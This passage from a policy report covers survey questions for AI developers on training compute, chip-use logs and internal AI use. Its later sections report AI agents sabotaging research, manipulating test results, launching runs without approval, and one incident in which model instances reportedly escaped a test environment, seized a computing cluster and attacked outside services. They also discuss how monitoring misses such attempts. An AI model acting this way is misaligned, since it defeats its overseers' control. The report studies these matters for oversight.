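| After that | Asks a court to enforce the subpoena, and refers wilful refusal to prosecutors |

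The visit is worth the trouble. Participation in the 2003 test was voluntary, yet interviewers persuaded 89% of the households they reached after mail and phone contact had gone unanswered. At a developer, a visit would also show whether the company was refusing to answer or couldn't find the figures.

The agency should follow the timetable every quarter and for every company. If it lets one late return pass without a letter, the other companies will learn that the deadline is optional, as the operators of Europe's data centres seem to have done. The agency's lawyers should finish drafting the subpoena before day 45.

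Officials also have to make decisions while they wait, and can plan for the most worrying answer that is still plausible. If a developer won't give the date of its next large training run, the government's testers should prepare for the earliest date the developer's chips would allow. This needs no new legal power, and it gives the developer a reason to correct the assumption.

### Handling "don't know"

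The form should ask a company that can't answer a question to explain why, because the remedy depends on the reason. If a colleague of the respondent has the figure, the item is incomplete and the 14-day period applies.

If a company never recorded the requested information, it should give its best estimate as a range, explain how it reached that estimate, and state when it will start keeping the record. The regulator might accept this for one quarter, or two if the company has to build new systems. After that, "not recorded" should count as a failure to answer, or companies will have a reason not to keep awkward records.

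If a supplier has the figure, the company should name that supplier so that the agency can ask it directly. The makers of cars and medical devices couldn't force their suppliers to reveal who had made a chip, but a government with compulsory powers can require a cloud company to answer.

Estimates are more useful if the company also rates its confidence in them. In the chip survey, BIS had companies rate their knowledge of their products' chips on a six-point scale, and 17% reported full confidence while 19% reported no knowledge at all. By value, companies with full confidence put the Chinese-made share at 1.6%, those with fairly high confidence at 0.7%, and those with less at 1.1%. BIS took this consistency as a sign that the overall estimate of 1.3% was about right.

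That is only modest support, because the companies that didn't know may all have guessed from the same general impression of the market. The overall estimate rests more on three large companies with unusually good records, which accounted for 80% of the estimated use of Chinese-made chips. In a survey of AI developers, the accuracy of the total will also depend mostly on the records of the largest firms. If the developer with 35% of compute could say only that it used between 50% and 70% of it for research, that alone would give the industry figure a range of 7 percentage points.

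Officials should also treat "don't know" answers the same way every quarter. Studies of AI use based on the Annual Business Survey exclude firms that gave this answer from their calculations, while Bonney and colleagues include them, partly because some firms that didn't know whether they were using AI expected to be using it within six months. Comparing the two sets of rates requires recalculating one of them.

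A "don't know" can also be the most important answer on the form. If a developer can't tell how many experiments its AI agents started without anyone's approval, its managers can't know either. The regulator should ask about that without waiting for next quarter's figures.

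## Asking about computing power

A government can ask a developer how many FLOP went into training a particular model, and how the company used all its chips over a quarter. Developers can answer both questions mostly from existing records, but two honest companies could give very different answers unless the form specifies what to count and in what unit.

### Estimating the FLOP in one training run

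The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* the peak number of operations each can do in a second, and *U* the share of that peak they reached on average. One of the Commission's examples is a language model whose developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

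Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. A company can look up how many chips it used, for how long, and their peak speed, but it has to measure or guess what share of that speed they achieved. Suppose 25,000 H100s train a model for 90 days. At 50% utilisation the run used 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 55% it used 1.06 × 10²⁶. That five-point difference takes the run over the 10²⁶ threshold in several American rules.

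The peak speed can mislead too, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. A developer that trained at 8 bits but entered the 16-bit speed would report roughly half the true figure.

The second method starts from the design of the model:

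C ≈ 6 × P × D

where *P* is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training, counting repeats. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in all. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

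The formula fits only "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion overstates the compute twentyfold. The form should ask for the number of parameters used per token.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, one from chip schedules and one from the model's design, so that officials can ask about any large gap between them. This check takes little effort, and a mistake in one set of records is unlikely to appear in the other. It works best for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. The hardware method is more dependable there, because generating an attempt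 takes about two operations per parameter for each token instead of six, and the developer may discard most of the attempts. This stage's computing use is no longer negligible. Erben and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute for the R1 model on post-training.

EU rules let a company estimate computing power by any method, as long as its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. It must also document its assumptions and the uncertainties. So a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Officials should closely check any report above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, which is 10²⁵ divided by 1.3.

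The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so an allowance of 30% is equivalent to only about two months of growth. Disagreements over what to include can change the total by much more than that.

### What counts towards the total

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for writing standards that companies can't easily game:

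1. Count all the compute and technical costs of developing a model, including versions the developer abandoned.
2. Leave out the compute behind open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a reason for every estimate and exemption.
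6. Set separate thresholds for compute and cost, so that crossing either one triggers the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

The second principle needs an exception, or a company could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute for anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. The sixth principle exists because developers can spend more money to use less compute, or the reverse. For example, they can pay people to write data, which is expensive but uses almost no compute, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but uses a lot.

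The EU's general rule is just as broad as the first principle. A company should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. But the European Commission then lists exclusions, and these produce a much narrower total:

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and later training of the model itself | Counts | Counts |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
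| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count, unless the developer released it recently |
| Failed experiments and abandoned versions | Does not count if the only benefit was what staff learned | Counts, though basic research is a grey area |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts |
| Evaluations | Does not count | Counts, unless the only aim is to reduce risks to society |
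| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts | Does not count if it adds no capability |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the EU counts the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. This also means the company doesn't have to track which samples it kept. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The EU doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher, but it does count the compute the teacher used to generate private training data for the student.

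A developer might spend 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, 1 × 10²⁵ on later training, 1 × 10²⁵ on private synthetic data, 1 × 10²⁵ on versions it abandoned and 4 × 10²⁵ on a teacher model. The total is 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the EU's rules and 1.2 × 10²⁶ under the first principle of Casper and colleagues, which is 71% more for the same computation.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the danger with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. The figure excluded the costs of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which the company had not published. But DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's base model, so a rule that counts teachers would have to specify which version of a teacher it means and how to avoid circular counting.

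The EU's exclusions have better justifications than industry's convenience. Staff apply the lessons of a failed experiment to many later models, so any way of dividing its compute among them is arbitrary. Counting a teacher in full for each student also inflates the industry total. If a teacher that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP trains five students, adding up the students' totals overcounts by 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But leaving the teacher out hides the main reason a small student model is so capable.

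A survey can ask for each item in the table separately, along with the name of any teacher model, so that officials can work out either total. The fifth principle, itemised reporting, is therefore more useful to a survey than agreement on the first. Because developers keep adjusting finished models, firms should give a date with each total and name the model that the developer started from.

Casper and colleagues criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidelines that would exclude discarded versions and repeated calculations, because developers could then keep a large part of their work out of the count. They are right that such exclusions invite abuse, and the EU later adopted similar ones. But an abandoned run still uses chips, so the second question, about everything the company did with its chips, covers what the first one leaves out.

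### Logging every job

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, gives the most detailed plan for answering the second question. It proposes slowing the development of more capable AI by limiting the share of chips that companies use for it, which requires someone to know that share. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), published a week earlier, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development depends on reports of how companies allocate their chips. A government that does not intend to slow AI development could use the same procedure to watch how fast research is growing.

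The company starts with a database of every job that runs on its chips and the chip-hours each job used. Dean and Larsen sort the jobs into four types: research and development, running models for customers, running models for the company's own staff, and monitoring. Every entry records who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. Entries for research jobs also include the code, the data and, if an AI agent started the job, a link to that agent. A developer could use those links to answer the question drafted earlier about research runs that no person approved.

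For jobs that answer customers, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the results. It also includes the text, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep it. Under such a contract, an auditor can see that a job ran and how big it was, but can't read the text to confirm that it was ordinary customer work.

### One unit for every type of chip

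The second step is to add up hours from different types of chip. This requires an exchange rate between the types, and the choice of rate can change the answer even when the firm's use of its chips stays the same. Suppose a firm uses 100,000 type A chips to serve customers and 50,000 type B chips for research. If one B counts as three As, research has the equivalent of 150,000 type A chips out of 250,000, or 60% of compute. If one B counts as two As, research has 100,000 out of 200,000, or 50%.

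Both ratios may be correct. Training speed depends mostly on how fast chips multiply and exchange results. When a model answers a user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip often spends longer fetching the model's parameters from memory than multiplying them. A chip with fast arithmetic and ordinary memory may therefore do the work of three older chips in training but only two in serving customers.

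Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. Li, who works at Epoch AI, applies the index to chip sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. On this index, the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An official who relied on the raw figure would badly underestimate how quickly the industry could expand its use of agents.

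Dean and Larsen would have each company publish its conversion ratios. This would be useful but not enough for a survey, because two companies could use different but reasonable ratios, and their figures would not be comparable. The agency should set the ratios in a table that covers every common chip and states the numerical precision assumed. Companies should then report unconverted hours for each type of chip and each use, which the agency would convert. The firm in the example would enter 216 million hours on type A chips for customers and 108 million hours on type B chips for research over a 90-day quarter.

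If the agency later finds a better ratio, it can recalculate every earlier quarter from the plain hours. No single ratio suits every kind of work, but an official who is watching for change can tolerate an error that stays the same from one quarter to the next.

### Sorting the jobs

Next, the company classifies its jobs, most with AI and some by hand. Dean and Larsen most want to separate out "capabilities" compute, which covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, making or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these. A job with any positive effect on capabilities goes in this category, even if it also makes models safer.

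The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle, because of breakdowns, spare chips held in reserve or new machines not yet in service. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of the result:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
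| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

With the 2% that feeds back into training, capabilities take 66%. A company that left out idle chips would divide 64 by 93 and report 69% for the first row instead of 64%. The form also has to specify whether a reserved chip that is waiting for data counts as idle. Counting it as in use is simpler, because the log already records which chips each job has reserved.

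Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder than any of this. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicted that regulators would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own work than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture of the two. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The group's preferred solution was to require companies to publish the code and results of whatever they call safety research. A company that labeled capabilities work as safety research would then be giving its discoveries to competitors for free.

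Dean and Larsen's broad definition suits a confidential survey, unlike that remedy, because an official can apply it without judging what a researcher mainly intended. They admit that it leaves many edge cases, but argue that the exact line matters little if a company can't gain much capability from the compute outside it. However, under this definition, a developer that spent heavily on research with both effects would look the same as one that spent nothing on safety.

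A third box, for research that improves both capabilities and safety, would help. Suppose that of the 64% in the example, 50 points went to research that only improves capabilities and 14 to research that also improves safety. An official worried about the pace of AI progress would use the 64%, while one who wanted to know how much effort went into safety could add the 14 to the 4% that went to other research and treat 18% as an upper limit. Companies would be tempted to put too much in the third box, but this would not lower the capabilities total.

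### Disclosure and audit

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the allocation every two weeks. A quarterly survey could instead ask for weekly figures, which take little extra work to report once the log exists and would show bursts that are not visible in a quarterly total. If research took 90% of a company's compute for two weeks and 50% for the other eleven, the quarterly figure would be 56%.

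Each disclosure would also explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would describe perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 5% of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, the chance that the 30 would include at least one misplaced project is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be 26%. So the sample would probably reveal a large error and miss a small one, and it would reveal an error only if the reader could recognise a misplaced project from the company's own description.

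Dean and Larsen think misreporting should carry a penalty. They would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it into financial filings or a regulation with stronger sanctions. A compulsory survey carries a penalty for misreporting from the start.

According to Lifland, an auditor must then establish that the compute the auditor can see is split as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute. The auditor can check the first by reading logs and questioning staff. Checking the second requires outside evidence, such as chip sales and electricity use, because hidden chips would not be in the logs.

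The figures can be wrong even if nobody plans to deceive. A job may be mislabelled, an outside firm may do research for the company on computers that the log doesn't cover, or work for customers may produce training data that the company doesn't declare. Dean and Larsen point out that when a measure has consequences, staff can drift towards whatever makes it look good, and some may mislead their own executives. They also expect the duty to disclose to make chief executives and boards check much harder, since nobody wants to sign a false statement.

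Dean and Larsen do not think this basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because of the pressure a limit would create. Under the cap they have in mind, about 15% on capabilities, a company that now spends 66% would have to give up more than three quarters of that work while wondering whether its competitors were doing the same. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

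The 6% is their own estimate, not the result of an audit at any company. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail". An error of this size also matters more when the reported figure is small. If the 6% means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a reported 64% could be anything from 58% to 70%, and most decisions would be the same. A reported 15% could be 21%, which would mean 40% more capabilities research than the company had declared.

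Firms have much less reason to misreport in a survey that isn't tied to a cap, so the basic version is good enough to start with. They would have more reason if a government later used the same figures to enforce a limit, as the recommendations that California's governor announced in November could allow. Before then, the agency should have auditors test the log at each developer and record how many jobs they had to reclassify. The agency could then replace the estimate with a measured error rate.

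## Asking about AI used inside the developer

A log of every job on a developer's chips includes the jobs its models do for its own staff. Adding up those staff jobs should show how much of the company's work its models have taken on, but the total depends on which models and kinds of work the survey form covers.

### Ten million hours or forty million

Kwon and Casper count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged" work, even if customers can use the same model. They define privileged work as work that materially shapes the developer's research or the systems it depends on. Their list covers AI research, machine-learning engineering, making training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

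Suppose a developer's research agents use 40 million chip-hours in a month, 30 million on a model that customers can also buy and 10 million on an unreleased one. Internal deployment is 10 million chip-hours under the first definition, which counts only unreleased models, and 40 million under the second, which counts both. If the company starts selling the unreleased model a month later and changes nothing else, the first figure falls to zero and the second stays at 40 million. A company could lower its figure under the first definition by giving a single friendly customer access to the model.

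The broader definition is better for measuring automation, because an agent that rewrites training code raises the same questions about control whether or not people outside the developer can use it. The narrower figure is still useful because outsiders can't test an unreleased model, so they can't judge what a thief could do with it.

The privileged-work definition also has a gap. Read strictly, it covers a model that evaluates other models but not one being evaluated. It would therefore leave out the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, because they were being tested at the time.

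The form should therefore collect chip-hours for privileged work and for everything else staff do with the models, each split between models that outsiders can use and models they can't, with a separate line for models being tested. Officials could then work out the total under either definition. A company may also run a released model for its own staff with fewer safeguards, or let it compute for far longer than customers can. The form should count that version as unreleased.

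### How a company divides its compute and its money

Chan and colleagues propose 14 ways to track the automation of AI research. Some rely on experiments, such as testing models on research tasks, and others on staff surveys or company records. They suggest that governments start with four, collected confidentially: the distribution of compute, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems try to subvert the research.

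A company divides its compute among training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for its own staff and agents) and serving customers. If AI is taking over research, internal inference should grow faster than customer use. Suppose internal inference doubles from 20 million to 40 million chip-hours. If customer use also doubles, from 100 million to 200 million, the company may simply have grown. But if customer use rises only to 120 million, the ratio of internal to customer inference goes from 20% to 33%, and staff are probably relying on the models more.

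The ratio can move for other reasons, such as a price cut that brings in customers and lowers it. A more efficient model might let agents do twice as much work in the same number of hours, so the ratio would not change even though automation had risen. A company could also hide growth in internal use by running its agents through the product it sells and counting the hours as customer use. Some of this miscounting could happen by accident, since OpenAI's researchers use Codex, a coding tool that the company also sells. The form should classify each job by who sent the request, regardless of which servers handled it.

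The capital share is

compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

where the total includes pay and all other costs. A developer that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75%. The share should rise as machines replace labour, and finance departments already hold the numbers. But one extra training run costing $4 billion would lift it to 83% without any automation, and a halving of chip prices would cut it to 60%. A company could also push the share down by renting chips cheaply from an affiliate or by valuing its employees' stock awards generously.

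Officials would learn more from the dollar amounts, with the cost of running agents on its own line. They could compare that cost with staff pay, as OpenAI did in its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The result depends heavily on which price they use. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which equals the daily pay of an employee who earns $600,000 a year and works 250 days. If running the models cost OpenAI a third of the list price, the figure would be $800. The form should specify cost or list price, and probably collect both.

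### AI in high-stakes decisions

Compute and spending don't show how much AI influences a company's decisions. Chan and colleagues propose that staff answer a few questions each time the company makes a major decision, such as launching a large training run, dividing compute among teams or deploying a model. Staff would mark whether AI had proposed the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They would also rate how crucial AI had been and describe any human oversight of it.

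Asking developers about AI's part in decisions can reveal influence that usage figures miss. OpenAI found in September that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. But a recommendation to start a training run may take one paragraph, while the code for the run takes thousands of lines, so counting tokens makes AI's influence on decisions look tiny even if people follow its advice every time.

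The answers are subjective, and researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Someone can also ask a model what to do and retype the answer as their own memo. The measure does not assess whether the decisions were good.

A compulsory form could reduce the subjectivity by relying on approval records. For each decision of a listed type, the company would state the date, who signed, whether the file contained an AI recommendation, and whether the final decision matched it. The list would be short enough for an official to read. Percentages would be misleading, because with ten decisions a quarter, each decision would change the figure by ten points.

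### Counting attempts at subversion

A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine the research it is working on, for example by sabotaging an experiment, inserting a hidden weakness into code or manipulating test results. For each incident, Chan and colleagues would have the company record what the system attempted, on which task, how staff detected it, how severe it was, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rising count would mean the research needs more supervision.

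Companies could easily count the same events differently. In the Hugging Face incident, according to IFP, several instances of OpenAI's models worked together to escape a restricted test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services. One company might report a single incident, another might report one per instance, and a third might leave out the attacks on outsiders because they weren't aimed at its own research. The form needs a rule, such as counting linked actions as one incident and giving the number of instances involved.

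Under-detection is a bigger problem, because a company that stops looking will report zero, while one with good monitoring will look worse than its rivals. The count only makes sense alongside the share of agent activity that the company monitors and the share of planted attempts that its monitors catch in tests. Chan and colleagues propose such tests as a separate measure.

Suppose company A reports 12 incidents. It monitors 90% of its agents' activity and catches 80% of planted attempts. Company B reports 3, monitors 20% and catches half. A rough estimate of the true number is

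reported incidents ÷ (share monitored × share caught)

which gives about 17 for A and 30 for B. Company B reported a quarter as many incidents and probably had nearly twice as many. The estimate assumes that unmonitored activity resembles the rest and that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones. The second assumption is probably too kind to the companies. Charnock and colleagues mention that a researcher from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

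A compulsory form should also ask for one of the other ten measures, a list of the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. Companies already have to make these decisions to set up their agents. Written permissions can differ from practice, but officials can check them against the job log.

### Turning open questions into figures

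Charnock and colleagues sort their proposed disclosures into four categories. Most of the questions suit a published report, where a developer explains itself in prose. An official who wants to compare companies would have to tighten them:

| Category | A question they propose | A version that officials can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication? | Chip-hours for each week of the quarter |
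| Usage | Do models generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Agent-hours in sessions of each length |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place, and how has the developer stress-tested them? | Date of each test, number of attempts, number caught |
| Governance | Which uses does the developer prohibit? | The same list, with the number of breaches found |

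Because the second question says "generally", an accurate answer can leave out almost all of the time agents spend running. If agents run 90 sessions of one minute and 10 sessions of ten hours, the typical session lasts a minute, but the long sessions account for 100 of the 101.5 hours.

The first question shows how easy it is to apply the definition of internal deployment inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues explain the question as the share of inference on internally deployed models compared with public models. But their definition counts a public model that does privileged work as internally deployed, so that model belongs on both sides of the comparison.

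One proposal is for developers to start with four disclosures that its proponents think carry little cost or risk: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from its public models', what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Only the last is a number, and a company could easily raise it without reviewing the most important changes. If agents make 5,000 changes and experts review 4,500 trivial ones but skip the 500 that matter, the company can truthfully report 90%. Asking also for the number of lines changed, split into reviewed and unreviewed, would make this harder to hide.

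Charnock and colleagues suggest a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. They concede that nobody has yet defined a significant change and that frequent triggers might lead companies to rush.

### The quarterly filing and the four-day notice

ARI takes the timetable for its proposed quarterly filings from American securities law, which requires listed companies to file a financial report each quarter (a 10-Q) and a notice soon after a major event (an 8-K). An AI developer would have to file a notice within four business days of discovering a material change, and include any steps the change had triggered under its own safety framework. Congress would write four broad categories of disclosure into law and leave the subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator, so that the scheme could still work if companies changed how they build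 AI. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on ARI's plan in October, as a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

The main figure in each category would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. ARI pairs it with figures on human review, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, and with a test of whether the oversight is meaningful. The test requires that reviewers can step in before an AI system's output enters the wider research, have enough information to judge its safety, retain real control, and receive no more output than they can assess.

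Most of this test calls for judgement, but officials can quantify the last condition. If 20 reviewers each work six hours a day and together review 3,600 outputs, they have an average of two minutes for each one. A developer that reports reviewing every output for two minutes is describing quite different oversight from one that reports reviewing 10% of outputs for an hour each.

The four-day notice has a loophole because the clock starts on "discovering" a change, and a company that calculates its figures only at the end of the quarter can't discover a change in the second week. The rules should require weekly calculations and define the trigger in the same units as those calculations. For example, a company might have to file if agents' share of research compute rose by ten percentage points within four weeks, or if an agent launched a large training run without approval for the first time.

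### Felt faster, measured slower

The best evidence for ranking auditable measures above companies' own estimates, as ARI does, comes from programmers who misjudged their own speed.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

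A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the programmer remembered it taking about 80. A survey of these programmers would have reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had slowed them to about 0.84 times their normal speed, even though they answered honestly and soon after doing the work.

The trial was small, the programmers knew their projects unusually well, and the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so it doesn't show whether AI slows people down now. The relevant finding for a survey is the gap between perceived and measured speed, which better tools may not remove. People may judge speed by effort, and watching a model generate code is less tiring than typing it.

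METR tried to repeat the measurement with more programmers and newer tools. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that tasks now took programmers from the first trial 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR did not trust these numbers because some programmers refused to join a trial in which they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thought the real gain was larger.

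Staff estimates are unreliable, and the experiment that could correct them gets harder to run as fewer people are willing to work without AI. At a frontier developer in late 2026, a control group with no AI would be nearly impossible to recruit. Job logs, review records and accounts don't measure productivity either, but an auditor can find their errors. Staff estimates can stay on the form as a supplement if every company uses the same question and reports how many people answered it. A sudden jump in the answers would be a reason for the regulator to call the company.

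### What developers publish now

The three leading American developers have all published figures on how AI affects their own work.

OpenAI's November figures are the most detailed. Its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% by October, though it still varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

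By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and that developers then review it. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

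Anthropic's staff reported a mean fourfold gain in productivity from using Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in August the company estimated that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its research and development work.

| Developer | Published figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
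|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents finished alone, out of those researchers gave them | Estimate from usage data |
| OpenAI | $2,400 a day | The median researcher's use of AI, at list prices | Usage data |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | Change in the company's capability index | Test results |
| Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and people reviewed | Company figure |
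| Anthropic | 4 times | Gain in staff productivity | Staff estimates |
| Anthropic | 26% | Research and development work that AI leads | Rating on a scale of automation |

Anthropic's figure is about how productive people feel and Google's is about how fast models improve, so they don't show that AI is speeding up Anthropic fourfold and Google not at all. Both figures could be true of one company. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes coding four times faster, the project takes 60% + 10% = 70% of its former time, which is about 1.4 times faster. If the project also has to wait for chips, the gain is smaller still.

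The two figures that look most alike are no easier to compare. Anthropic counts AI as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Google would presumably count a change made this way among the 88% that needed human help. Of two companies working in the same way, one could therefore report that AI leads 26% of the work and the other that people are involved in nearly all of it.

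OpenAI's 46% success rate depends on which tasks its researchers give to agents. As agents improve, people give them harder work, so the rate could stay flat or fall while agents do more of the research. The rate may also depend on how the company treats uncertain outcomes. In September OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Suppose it judged 125 tasks, left out 25 as uncertain and counted 46 successes among the other 100. The true rate could be between 37%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, and 57%, if they all succeeded.

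The companies' incentives differ too. A developer that sells coding agents benefits from impressive numbers, while one worried about regulation may prefer modest ones. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear that governments will intervene. The same company's preference could also change from month to month.

A regulator could build on measures that some developers have already used. OpenAI sorted its agents' work with a list of research activities from Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Anthropic rated its work on a scale of automation, also from Epoch AI. If a regulator required every developer to use both the list and the scale, with worked examples for borderline cases, their figures would at least measure the same things.

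Tests of the models themselves also give conflicting results on whether progress has sped up. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests suggest its Mythos models started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

### A one-page form

A form for internal use could fit on a page if each line drew on a record that the company already keeps or could start keeping within a quarter or two:

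| Item | Unit | Period | Source record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models doing privileged work, released and unreleased | Chip-hours by chip type | Each week | Job log |
| 2. Models doing other staff work, released and unreleased | Chip-hours by chip type | Each week | Job log |
| 3. Models undergoing tests | Chip-hours by chip type | Each week | Job log |
| 4. Research runs: total, and those an agent launched without approval | Chip-hours by chip type | Quarter | Job log and approval records |
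| 5. Changes to training code and data: total, written by agents, and reviewed by a person | Number of changes and lines | Quarter | Code history |
| 6. Major decisions on training, compute and deployment, with any AI recommendation | List with dates and signatories | Quarter | Approval records |
| 7. Subversion incidents, share of agent activity monitored, and planted attempts caught | Numbers by severity, and percentages | Quarter | Incident files and monitoring tests |
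| 8. Research spending on agents, other compute, pay and everything else | Dollars, with agents at cost and list price | Quarter | Accounts |
| 9. Actions agents may take without approval | Yes or no for each listed action | Last day of quarter | Permission settings |
| 10. Each new internal model: first privileged use, and first outside access | Dates | Quarter | Access records |
| 11. Staff estimates of AI's effect on their speed (supplement) | Median, and number who answered | Quarter | Staff survey |

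The agency would convert the chip-hours to a common unit itself. Definitions and worked examples would go on a second sheet. Items 1 to 4 come from one log, so a company that has built that log for the compute questions can use it to fill in more than a third of the form.

The period matters most for the first three lines. A company could run its agents less in the month before a report, but weekly figures for the whole quarter would show the dip. Item 9 covers a single day, so a company could tighten its permissions on the last evening of the quarter and loosen them the next morning. An official who suspected this could compare the list in item 9 with the unapproved runs in item 4.

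### No agreed level of too much

A regulator with a complete set of these forms would still have no threshold to compare the answers with. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published measures would trigger limits. IFP finds that the government and the companies have not agreed on guidelines for managing a sudden acceleration caused by automated research.

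Companies do have thresholds of another kind, but no one can tell from a job log whether a model meets them. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. OpenAI's threshold covers a model as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

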